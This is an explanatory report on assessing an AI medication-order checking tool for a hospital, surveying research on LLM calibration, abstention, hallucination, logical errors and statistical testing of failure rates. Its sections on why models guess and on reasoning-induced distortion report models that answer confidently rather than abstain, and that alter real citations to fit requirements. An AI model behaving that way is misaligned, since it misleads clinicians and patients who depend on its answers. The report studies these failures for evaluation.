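In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) ran the irrelevant-note test on 38 models, giving them 60 graduate-level economics problems with and without a passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, from 59% to 46%. All but one model got worse, and the most affected lost 27 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't significantly reduce the loss caused by the passage, and reasoning models were not detectably better at resisting it.

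Each model answered every version five times. On average, the answers were about as stable with the irrelevant passage as without it, so repeating a question did little to reveal the drop in accuracy. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while the answers of reasoning models varied more. The study is a single-author preprint, and another language model graded the answers, although a second grading model agreed with 97.6% of the grades in a sample. The result also depends on every added passage being irrelevant, which other researchers can check only by requesting the problems.

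Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were more stable across their 15 wordings than models without that training, but results on some items still depended on the wording. Their stability measure also gives a high score to a model that gets an item wrong in every wording, so an assessor should report stability together with accuracy.

### Stated confidence and the option not to answer

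A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, for instance, 90% should be correct. To test this, the assessor has the tool state its confidence with each decision, groups the decisions by confidence and counts the correct ones. Here are invented results for 1,000 deliberately difficult orders:

| Stated confidence | Orders | Correct | Accuracy |
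|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 588 | 98% |
| 90% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

The tool is overconfident at every level, most of all at 90%. Weighting each gap by its share of orders gives an average calibration error of 4.1 percentage points (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5).

To be useful, confidence has to be calibrated, and it also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The tool is right on 883 of the 1,000 orders, so it would be perfectly calibrated on this set if it stated a confidence of 88.3% every time. But the pharmacist couldn't use that number to choose which orders to check.

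If it is, the hospital can use selective answering, in which the tool decides only when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes the other orders to the pharmacist. At a threshold of 99%, the tool in the table would decide 600 orders and get 2% of them wrong. At 90%, it would decide 900 and get 8% wrong. With no threshold, it would decide all 1,000 and get 11.7% wrong. A higher threshold means fewer errors but more work for the pharmacist. Even at the 99% threshold, the tool would make 12 errors, and its stated confidence of 99% would give her no warning of them.

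Two studies suggest that models' own judgments are a poor guide to when they will fail. Akimitsu asked models to rate the difficulty of each problem, and they rated problems with the irrelevant passage as easier, even though they got more of them wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* reports that most models were poor at predicting their own errors.

The probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained use a signal in the model's internal activity that doesn't appear in its output. They measured the chance that a probe would score a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. For GPT-OSS-20B, this was 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting but 0.64 at the highest, although the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more complicated probe reached 0.76 at the highest setting. The hospital could use such a probe only if the supplier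 gave access to the model's internal activity. The length of the model's reasoning is easier to see but hard to interpret, because GPT-OSS-20B wrote more both when it was more likely to fail and on problems that students found hard but it could solve reliably.

The older models that Zhou and colleagues tested abstained, or declined to answer, less often as developers trained them to follow instructions, and GPT-4 almost never abstained. The newer versions gave wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier ones had avoided, and models mostly didn't abstain more often on harder questions. One likely reason is that training often rewards a guess more than an admission of ignorance.

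The Dutch puzzles offer some newer, indirect evidence. The best human solver failed to answer 78 puzzles correctly and left 47 of them blank. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 25 and left seven of them blank, each time because it ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. But the instructions asked for a word, so this doesn't show what Sol would do if told it could pass.

The assessor can test this directly. The instructions should allow the tool to answer "refer to pharmacist", and the test should include orders that nobody could decide, such as one with an unreadable strength on the label. The tool should refer all of these. The test should also include clear orders, so that the assessor can count how many the tool refers unnecessarily.

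### How people generalise from one good answer

Staff will form their own view of what the tool can do, often from a few examples. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form such views. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task. People revised their estimates in fairly predictable ways, but their expectations were often wrong. For example, after seeing Llama-2 70B correctly calculate an economic quantity, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that participants who saw one answer to a question were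 much better at predicting whether a person would get a related question right than whether a model would.

To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's results:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the probability of success that people expect, y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight given to the model's errors. The score is the average divided by its highest possible value, so 1 means perfect expectations. An α of 1 represents someone who uses the model when success seems at least 50% likely, and an α of 99 represents someone who requires 99%.

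GPT-4 had the best score of eight models (0.569) when α was 1, but the worst (0.379) when α was 99. The much weaker Alpaca had the best score at 99 (0.392). At that weight, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. A strong model gives more right answers, and each can raise people's expectations for related questions, including those the model will get wrong.

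The difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and the researchers calculated both scores with a statistical model of people's expectations. For all eight models, people would have put the chance that a wrong answer was right at a little over 60%. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes the benefit of making fewer errors. The result therefore suggests that people don't doubt a stronger model's errors any more than a weaker one's, but it doesn't show that Alpaca would be safer for a hospital to use.

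A stronger model can cause more errors than a weaker one if people use it for the wrong tasks. Suppose a hospital has 600 orders for tablets, 300 for liquids and 100 for infusions. Tool A gets every tablet order right and everything else wrong. Staff soon notice and use it only for tablets, so it causes no errors. Tool B gets every tablet and infusion order right, and 90% of the liquids. Staff see it handle infusions, which they find difficult, and assume it can handle liquids too. They give it all 1,000 orders, and it gets 30 wrong.

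The hospital should therefore use test results rather than staff impressions to decide which types of order the tool may handle. Staff training should cover the tool's failures on orders that look easy. Vafa and colleagues estimated that people change their expectations 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so a few well-chosen failures may correct staff's expectations faster than a long run of successes.

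## Testing logical correctness apart from factual accuracy

Tests of difficulty, wording and confidence can help a pharmacist find the tool's wrong answers, but they don't show whether the tool got a fact wrong or drew a wrong conclusion from correct facts. The hospital needs to know which, because a better drug database can correct a false dose limit but not a failure to add two doses together.

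Suppose an order provides 3 g of paracetamol a day from one product and 2 g from another. The total is 5 g and the adult limit is 4 g, so the tool should block the order. Here are four explanations it might give:

| Tool's explanation | Facts | Reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both products contain paracetamol. The limit is 4 g. 3 + 2 = 5 g, which is over the limit. | Correct | Valid | Blocked (right) |
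| Both products contain paracetamol. The limit is 4 g. 3 g is below the limit, and so is 2 g. | Correct | Invalid | Allowed (wrong) |
| Both products contain paracetamol. The limit is 6 g. 3 + 2 = 5 g, which is below the limit. | One false | Valid | Allowed (wrong) |
| Both products contain paracetamol. The limit is 4 g. 3 × 2 = 6 g, which is over the limit. | Correct | Invalid | Blocked (right) |

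Factual accuracy is the share of a model's individual statements that are true, or that its source supports. Logical correctness depends on whether conclusions follow from their premises and whether answers contradict one another. For example, a tool might have to check whether the doses in an order add up to more than a limit. If it compares each dose with the limit separately, everything it states before its decision is true, so a checker who looked up each statement would find no error. If it multiplies the doses instead of adding them, even its decision can be right for some orders. But for an order of 1 g and 3.5 g, multiplying gives 3.5 g, and the tool would allow a real total of 4.5 g, which is over the limit.

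Researchers often call all of these failures "hallucinations". The word usually means plausible but false outputs, but *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also includes true statements that a model reaches by flawed reasoning, because these are correct only by coincidence.

### How developers raise factual accuracy

Developers can make a model's statements more accurate in several ways. With retrieval, a program searches trusted documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, so the hospital's tool could receive the official description of each product. Developers can also connect the model to other software, such as a drug database or a calculator, and train it to decline to answer when it lacks the information.

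The survey *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) divides hallucinations into knowledge-based and logic-based ones. It presents retrieval mainly as a remedy for missing or false knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning, external tools and translation into formal logic as remedies for invalid inference. The division helps in choosing a remedy, although many real errors involve both kinds.

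### Why models guess

Abstaining matters because models often guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the guessing to how models learn and how developers grade them.

A model learns patterns such as spelling in its initial training, so it rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday that it hasn't learned. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to distinguish cats from dogs, but no algorithm could learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph.

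To make the argument precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen plausible errors. A language model can sort them if a tester counts every statement above a certain probability as true. They prove that:

share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × (share of test statements sorted wrongly) − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

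Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and they argue it is small after initial training. Suppose a model has learned 80% of a set of birthdays and can do no better than chance on the rest. It will wrongly sort half of the test statements about the remaining 20%, which is 10% of the whole test. There are 364 wrong birthdays for each right one, so if δ is zero, at least 2 × 0.10 − 1/364, or 19.7%, of the birthdays it generates will be false. A related result gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least 20% of them wrong after initial training.

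This holds even if the training text contains no errors, and it doesn't depend on the transformer design. But it doesn't make false answers inevitable in a finished product, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a false birthday. Later training could teach a model to give that answer when it is unsure.

According to Kalai and colleagues, grading discourages models from saying "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and carries no penalty if wrong, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable model that abstains.

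OpenAI's own results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how this can mislead:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The model o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. In a talk on the research, Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, proposes giving one point for a right answer, none for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If the penalty for an error is nine points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 90%.

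The proof about initial training is sound under its assumptions. The explanation based on grading is plausible but harder to establish, because o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini differ in many ways besides how their developers graded them.

Better grading would help the hospital when the tool doesn't have a product's ingredients. It would help less with the tool that compares each dose with the limit separately, because that tool isn't missing any facts. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three in each of ten attempts. The word has one D, and the question contains everything needed to count it.

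### Facts that a model has but doesn't use

Testing a model on single statements doesn't measure whether it can use them together. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured both what models knew and whether they could combine it. They found pairs of scientists with similar careers, wrote descriptions that fitted either one, then added a fact that ruled one out. In a simple example, the model is told that a physicist made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein.

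The models had to choose between the two names without searching the web. They also answered two separate questions, one for each scientist, about the decisive fact. In another version of the test, the input included both scientists' profiles. These are the error rates over 2,925 descriptions:

| Model | Names only | Names only, where the model got both separate questions right | With profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
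| Claude Sonnet 4.6, less reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, more reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, less reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, more reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer errors than any of these (2.5% to 3.2%) when it had only the names, but a Gemini model had helped write the questions. In 36% to 80% of wrong choices, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both separate questions about the description correctly. A tester who scored only those questions would have concluded that the model had the knowledge it needed. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which would make these percentages too high.

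When given profiles containing the relevant facts, the models compared the two scientists almost perfectly. Many of the errors that looked like failures of logic therefore came from not recalling a fact when it was needed. A hospital can prevent some of these errors by retrieving the product descriptions and adding them to the tool's input.

Retrieval supplies premises, but the model still has to draw the conclusion. In another part of their study, Hu and colleagues tested this with 500 questions about everyday choices, each of which stated all the important circumstances. The idea came from a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there to be washed. In one test question, payroll scans receipts, while the toll agency needs the original for a refund. The user asks what to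 submit to payroll, and a model wrongly chose the original.

Claude chose wrongly in 16.2% of cases, GPT in 8.8%, Gemini in 3.6% and DeepSeek's model without reasoning in 36.4%. Every question included a tempting wrong answer by design, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower. Some official answers are a matter of judgment, such as whether to message a busy theatre operator or walk over and speak. But a search of trusted documents would not have prevented the receipt error, because the question already stated both offices' requirements.

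### Familiar patterns in place of inference

Hu and colleagues suggest that models make these errors because common associations in their training text outweigh the details of the question. In their theory, a wrong answer is more likely when the familiar association appeared more often in the training text than the one needed for the right answer. Suppose the text linked short distances with walking 50 times as often as it linked car washes with driving. If the details of the question favoured driving by ten to one, the odds would still be five to one for walking.

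The theory is difficult to test on commercial models because their training text is secret. The researchers checked whether models favored famous people, measuring fame by features such as the views and length of each scientist's Wikipedia page. They found the opposite. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning erred on 8.2% of descriptions when the wrong scientist was more famous and on 13.5% when the wrong scientist was not. The researchers conclude that the harmful associations must be more specific, such as a link between a scientist and an award, but they did not measure how often those links occurred.

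An older finding, the "reversal curse", also involves learned facts that a model can't use in a new direction. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". A model might name a celebrity's mother, but fail to name the celebrity when asked who the mother's child is. The problem affected facts learned in training, and models could usually reverse a statement in their input. Other researchers later reduced the effect by also training models on reversed text, so the finding is weak evidence about current models.

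Models can also substitute a remembered solution for the required inference, as some did with Malek and colleagues' simplified chameleon puzzle.

### Step errors and mathematical proofs

A small error rate at each step can make a long argument unreliable. Suppose a deduction has 20 steps, each of which depends on the ones before, and the model gets each step right 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the whole deduction is correct with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. A tester who scored the steps separately would report 98% accuracy, even though a third of the deductions would contain a mistake. To limit mistakes to one deduction in 1,000, the model could get no more than about one step in 20,000 wrong.

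Real steps probably don't fail independently. Errors might cluster in hard problems. For example, a model might make no errors in 90% of its deductions and get 20% of the steps wrong in the rest. Its average accuracy would still be 98% per step, but about 90% of its whole deductions would be correct. Reasoning models can also notice and correct earlier mistakes. A tester therefore has to measure how often whole deductions are valid, because this can't be calculated from the accuracy of single steps alone.

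Mathematical proofs are useful for testing logic separately from factual accuracy, because one faulty step can invalidate a proof even when its conclusion is true. Suppose a student has to show that the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … approaches a finite number, and argues only that the terms shrink towards zero. The conclusion is correct, since the sum approaches 1, but the argument is invalid because it would also apply to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

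*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning models on 200 proof problems, ranging from junior high school to undergraduate level. Some models of the time scored around 90% on competition problems with numerical answers. On the proofs, the best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 59.5%. OpenAI's o3 scored 32.5%, and four models scored 15% or less.

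Most of the faulty proofs broke a rule of logic or algebra, relied on an unstated assumption, used a vague argument, or left out an essential part. One kind of logical error is to conclude from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d. With a = 1, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 5, that would mean 0 < −3. The researchers also asked three of the models to check their work for such errors. The best version of this instruction raised o4-mini's score from 21% to 24.5% and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1's from 37% to 37.5%.

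The gap between 90% and 59.5% doesn't measure how often a right answer comes with an invalid argument, because the competition scores come from different problems and Guo and colleagues did not score final answers separately from proofs on their own set. A language model also graded the proofs. It mostly agreed with human graders but was stricter, and it rejected some correct proofs for using an unfamiliar theorem without proving it. Even so, the study shows that high scores for final answers were a poor guide to whether the models of early 2025 could produce a complete, valid proof.

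### Answers that contradict each other

The hospital can detect some logical errors by asking the tool two related questions. Suppose the tool allows the order for 3 g of paracetamol a day from one product and 2 g from the other, but answers no when the assessor asks whether an adult may take 5 g a day. Each answer might seem plausible by itself, but they can't both be right.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models for contradictions of this kind. Each model had to produce something that met a requirement, then judge whether it had done so. For instance, a model had to edit a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answer the edited question. Sometimes it chose a different option. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example and listed its attributes, then denied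 that the example had all of them.

The tests covered 491 concepts. The models differed widely in how often their own answers were consistent with each other, and their scores on the original benchmark questions didn't explain the differences. When the researchers repeated 200 of the tests five times each, 92% of the runs on average gave the most common result, so random sampling explains little of the inconsistency.

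As with metamorphic tests, a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency with how often they repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers allowed for the models' scores on medical exam questions. This comparison covers very few models and does little to explain why they differed. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. Removing one test, in which models judged correct answers with incomplete explanations, also weakened the link considerably. The result is therefore too uncertain to show that consistency causes mistakes.

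### When reasoning distorts facts

More reasoning can also make a model follow instructions better while making some of its facts less accurate. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend ten well-known articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. Every article had to come from a peer-reviewed journal, although computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences. The models could not search for information and were told to fill in every field, which left no room to answer "I don't know".

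Student annotators looked up each article. They counted it as a violation if it existed but wasn't a journal article, as a distortion if the model had changed its details to make it look like one, and as a fabrication if it didn't exist:

| | Violations | Distortions | Fabrications (out of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 74.8% | 4.8% | 20 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 13.2% | 10.8% | 27 |
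| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 66.0% | 6.8% | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 26.0% | 12.8% | 30 |

One model presented a real NeurIPS conference paper as an article in an IEEE journal, with an invented issue and page numbers. This kind of distortion is harder to detect than a fabrication because a search for the title finds a real paper.

Reasoning also brought a large benefit, though Niimi calls the trade-off a fundamental limitation. If the three kinds of error don't overlap, the share of recommendations that were real journal articles rose from about 12% to about 65% for GPT-5.2 and from about 21% to about 49% for Gemini. Recommendations with fully accurate details rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini. The increase in GPT-5.2's fabrications is small enough to be due to chance. The study covers only one task, chosen because the best-known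 papers often failed to meet the requirement.

The hospital could create the same problem with a form that requires the tool to enter a strength for every order, so the form should let the tool mark any field as unknown. The assessor should also check the facts again whenever the supplier has the tool reason more, even if its decisions have improved.

### Gains from checkable answers

Language models may still be able to reason validly. Developers now train reasoning models on large numbers of problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations and coding tasks. This training rewards correct answers, whether or not a human rater would find the argument convincing. By late 2026, models had become far better at mathematics, and the proof scores from 2025 no longer describe the best systems.

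The older results already show part of this improvement. DeepSeek-R1's score on the proofs rose from 14% to 37% between its January and May 2025 versions. In Hu and colleagues' test, more reasoning reduced Claude's error rate from 19.0% to 2.6% on descriptions where it had answered both separate questions correctly.

Success in mathematics is still incomplete evidence that a tool can handle medication orders. A tool that multiplies 3 by 2 when it should add them can still reach the right decision, and a program that checks only the final decision would reward it, although enough varied problems would eventually expose the error. A mathematical problem also usually states everything the solver needs, whereas in a hospital the tool may have to work out whether a new order replaces yesterday's or adds to it.

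The evidence supports the limited claim that better factual accuracy doesn't guarantee better logic. The hospital can avoid some of the difficulty by having an ordinary program do the addition. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found that without tools, overall accuracy on a set of computational problems fell by 16.8% for GPT-5 and 44% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. But the language model must still recognise that both products count towards the limit, because a calculator can only add the doses it is given.

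### Varying the inference and the facts separately

An assessor can find out whether the tool makes logical or factual errors by first supplying all the facts and varying only the inference, then withholding the facts and keeping the inference simple.

Srivastava and colleagues describe a method in which one program generates each problem from random numbers and another computes the correct answer. There are so many possible problems that a model is very unlikely to have seen the same one in training. The assessor can generate medication orders this way, including many that the tool should allow, so that the tool can't pass by blocking everything.

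For the inference test, each order lists two products with invented names, the paracetamol in each tablet, the number of tablets and the daily limit. The tool first checks whether each product's dose is within the limit, then whether the combined dose is. Both tasks require the same facts, but only the second requires adding the two doses. The assessor can make the inference harder by adding a third product without paracetamol, or a lower limit for patients under 50 kg.

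For the facts test, the assessor uses real products but leaves out their ingredients and the limit, so the tool has to recall these or retrieve them from its usual database. Some products should be rare, some should have similar names, and one should have a recently changed formula. The tool again judges each dose by itself, which keeps the inference simple. Finally, it judges the combined doses without being given the facts, as it would have to on the ward.

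The assessor should use the same quantities throughout, so that the conditions differ only in the products' names, the facts supplied and the inference required. These are invented results for 1,000 orders in each condition:

| | Each dose by itself | Combined dose |
|---|---|---|
| All facts supplied | 2 wrong | 40 wrong |
| Tool must recall or retrieve the facts | 30 wrong | 110 wrong |

When the tool is given all the facts, errors rise from 2 to 40 if it has to combine the doses. A program that always adds up the paracetamol from every product might prevent the extra errors, but a better database won't. When the tool checks each dose separately, errors rise from 2 to 30 if it has to find the facts itself. The hospital can reduce the added errors with a more complete database or by letting the tool refer unfamiliar products to the pharmacist.

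If the two problems were unrelated, the tool would make about 70 errors when it has to both find the facts and combine the doses, but it makes 110. The other 40 or so may be orders for which the tool can find each fact when asked but doesn't use it in the calculation, as happened with the scientists. The supplier could try making the tool list the paracetamol in every product before it adds the doses, and the assessor could then repeat the test.

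The assessor should also read the explanations for a sample of the correct decisions and mark whether each stated fact is true and whether the decision follows from the stated facts. A tool that multiplies the doses will still decide correctly on the order for 3 g and 2 g, and only its explanation will reveal the mistake.

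## Estimating failure rates by sampling

To show with 95% confidence that the tool marks at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous orders as safe, the assessor has to draw dangerous orders at random and count the ones the tool misses. The assessor can't rely on the deliberately difficult orders that test logic and facts, because they aren't a random sample.

### How many cases the claim needs

Suppose the tool's true miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the highest rate the hospital will tolerate. It handles a random dangerous order correctly with probability 0.999, and n such orders in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. The assessor wants a test that this tool would pass by luck only 5% of the time:

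0.999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The tool must therefore handle 2,995 dangerous orders without a miss. A worse tool would be less likely to pass. For other limits, dividing 3 by the tolerated failure rate gives almost the same number of cases as the exact calculation, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A supplier who reports 100 cases without a failure has shown only that the failure rate is probably below about 3%.

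The 95% means that an unacceptable tool has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a tool that passed is acceptable, which also depends on how likely the tool was to be acceptable before the test.

A test that allows no misses will also reject many good tools. Allowing one miss raises the number of orders to about 4,740, but gives a good tool a better chance:

| Misses allowed | Dangerous orders needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
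|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |

A tool whose miss rate is half the limit will probably fail all three tests. The supplier needs to aim for a much lower miss rate than the hospital requires, or pay for a much larger test.

The assessor must choose the number of allowed misses before testing starts. Suppose the tool misses one order in the first 2,995, and the assessor then extends the test to 4,740 and accepts the tool if it makes no more misses. A tool with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

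### Sampling dangerous orders directly

Only 1 order in 200 is dangerous, so a random sample of all orders would need about 599,000 orders (2,995 × 200) to include enough dangerous ones. That is 20 months of the hospital's orders, and somebody would have to identify the dangerous ones.

The assessor can avoid this by sampling only dangerous orders, for example from the pharmacists' records of orders they corrected. The tool then has to process 2,995 orders instead of 599,000. The assessor can measure false alarms on a separate sample of safe orders. A few hundred may be enough, because the hospital tolerates far more false alarms than missed dangerous orders.

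This shortcut assumes that the sampled orders resemble all the dangerous orders the tool will check, but the pharmacists' records contain only the errors that somebody noticed. Suppose pharmacists notice 90% of dangerous orders, and the tool misses 1 in 2,000 of these but 1 in 100 of the rest. The miss rate estimated from the records would be 0.5 in 1,000, but the true rate would be 1.45 in 1,000 (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10), which is over the limit. The hospital can find some of the missing cases by having two pharmacists recheck a random sample of orders that everyone had passed, and by reviewing injuries that led to an investigation.

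The assessor can also make dangerous orders by editing safe ones, for example by changing one tablet to ten. This provides as many dangerous orders as the test needs, but the result applies to the ward only if the edits resemble doctors' real errors and occur in similar proportions.

If the hospital sets a separate limit for each ward, each ward needs its own 2,995 dangerous orders. Twenty wards would need 59,900, or almost 33 years of the hospital's dangerous orders.

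### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

A limit of 1 in 1,000 is modest. If p is the failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in n cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool that only just meets the limit therefore has an 84% chance of missing at least one of the 1,825 dangerous orders in a year. For a 95% chance of missing none, the rate would have to be about 1 in 35,600. To show such a rate with 95% confidence, the assessor would need about 107,000 dangerous orders without a miss, or 58 years' worth.

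Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing would take too long to measure the reliability of systems such as aircraft controls. Designers often require the probability of failure to be as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for one failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

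Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement that follows each repair. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

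Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Many copies of a medication tool can process orders at once, but this may not make testing quick, because testers also have to determine whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli point out that this can take longer than running the system. The hospital would also run out of real examples of dangerous orders long before it ran out of computing time.

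Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), which they wrote in response to requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour (Littlewood and Strigini, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 2011). They argued that such requirements are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often of what they can demonstrate.

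A simple calculation shows how little a perfect record proves. Suppose an assessor starts with no information and treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After N cases without a failure, the probability that the next m cases will also be free of failures is:

(N + 1) / (N + m + 1)

If the tool handles a whole year's 1,825 dangerous orders without a miss, the chance that it will do the same next year is only about 50%. For a 95% chance, it would need about 19 years without a miss.

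*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, also acknowledges that statistical testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### What prior evidence can add

The 50% figure assumes that the assessor knows nothing except the test results. In practice, the assessor may also have results from an earlier version, records from other hospitals or evidence of careful development. Bayesian methods combine such evidence with the test results by starting from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. But few assessors could honestly specify a whole distribution, and a convenient choice of prior can produce almost any answer.

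Conservative Bayesian methods require the assessor to state only one or two beliefs, such as being 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Of all the priors that fit these beliefs, the methods use the one that gives the least favourable result.

For a test without failures, this worst case is easy to find. The favourable 90% of the probability goes on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, because any lower rate would make a perfect test more likely and so help the tool's case more. The other 10% goes just above 1 in 1,000, because a tool that barely exceeds the limit is the unacceptable tool most likely to pass. After n orders without a miss, the probability that the tool meets the limit is at least:

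θ × 0.9999ⁿ / (θ × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.999ⁿ)

Here θ is the assessor's prior confidence. Reaching a 95% probability that the tool is good takes 830 orders if θ is 90%, 1,731 if it is 80%, and 3,270 if it is 50%. The last figure is higher than the 2,995 orders in the ordinary test, but the comparison is imperfect because the ordinary test limits the chance of accepting a bad tool and doesn't calculate the probability that this tool is good.

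The main danger is an overconfident prior, because an assessor who starts with θ at 95% needs no test. An earlier version's record is also weaker evidence if the supplier has since retrained the model.

Prior evidence doesn't remove the problem with very low rates either. If the limit were one in a billion, an assessor who was already 90% confident that the rate was ten times lower would still need about 830 million cases. Engineers would also have to justify that confidence in a rate that nobody has been able to measure.

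### Grading with a language model

A program that has the right answers can grade the medication tool's decisions. Explanations and advice are harder to grade because acceptable answers can differ in wording and content. People can grade them, but grading thousands this way is expensive, so many developers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs.

The share of outputs that a judge flags is not the failure rate. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures, raises false alarms on 2% of good outputs and flags 3% of all outputs. If r is the true failure rate:

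0.03 = 0.90r + 0.02(1 − r)

r = (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.011

The true failure rate is 1.1%. In 10,000 outputs, the judge would catch about 102 of the 114 failures and raise 198 false alarms, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

The corrected figure is sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated false-alarm rate. If that rate were 1% instead of 2%, the true failure rate would be 2.2%. If it were 3%, the true failure rate would be zero. An assessor who found four false alarms when testing the judge on 200 good outputs could not rule out a false-alarm rate of either 1% or 3%.

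Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that takes this uncertainty into account. People grade a small random sample of outputs, and the judge grades the same outputs, which gives estimates of its catch rate (c) and false-alarm rate (f). The judge then grades a much larger sample of N outputs. The tester converts the tolerated failure rate (L) into the share of outputs that the judge would flag at that rate:

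L′ = f + (c − f)L

The tester then subtracts a safety margin and accepts the model only if the judge flags a smaller share than the result. For a 5% chance of accepting a bad model, the margin is:

1.645 × √[L′(1 − L′)/N + L²c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/m₀]

Here m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failures and good outputs in the sample that people graded. The first term under the root accounts for chance variation in the large sample. The other two account for errors in the estimates of the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate.

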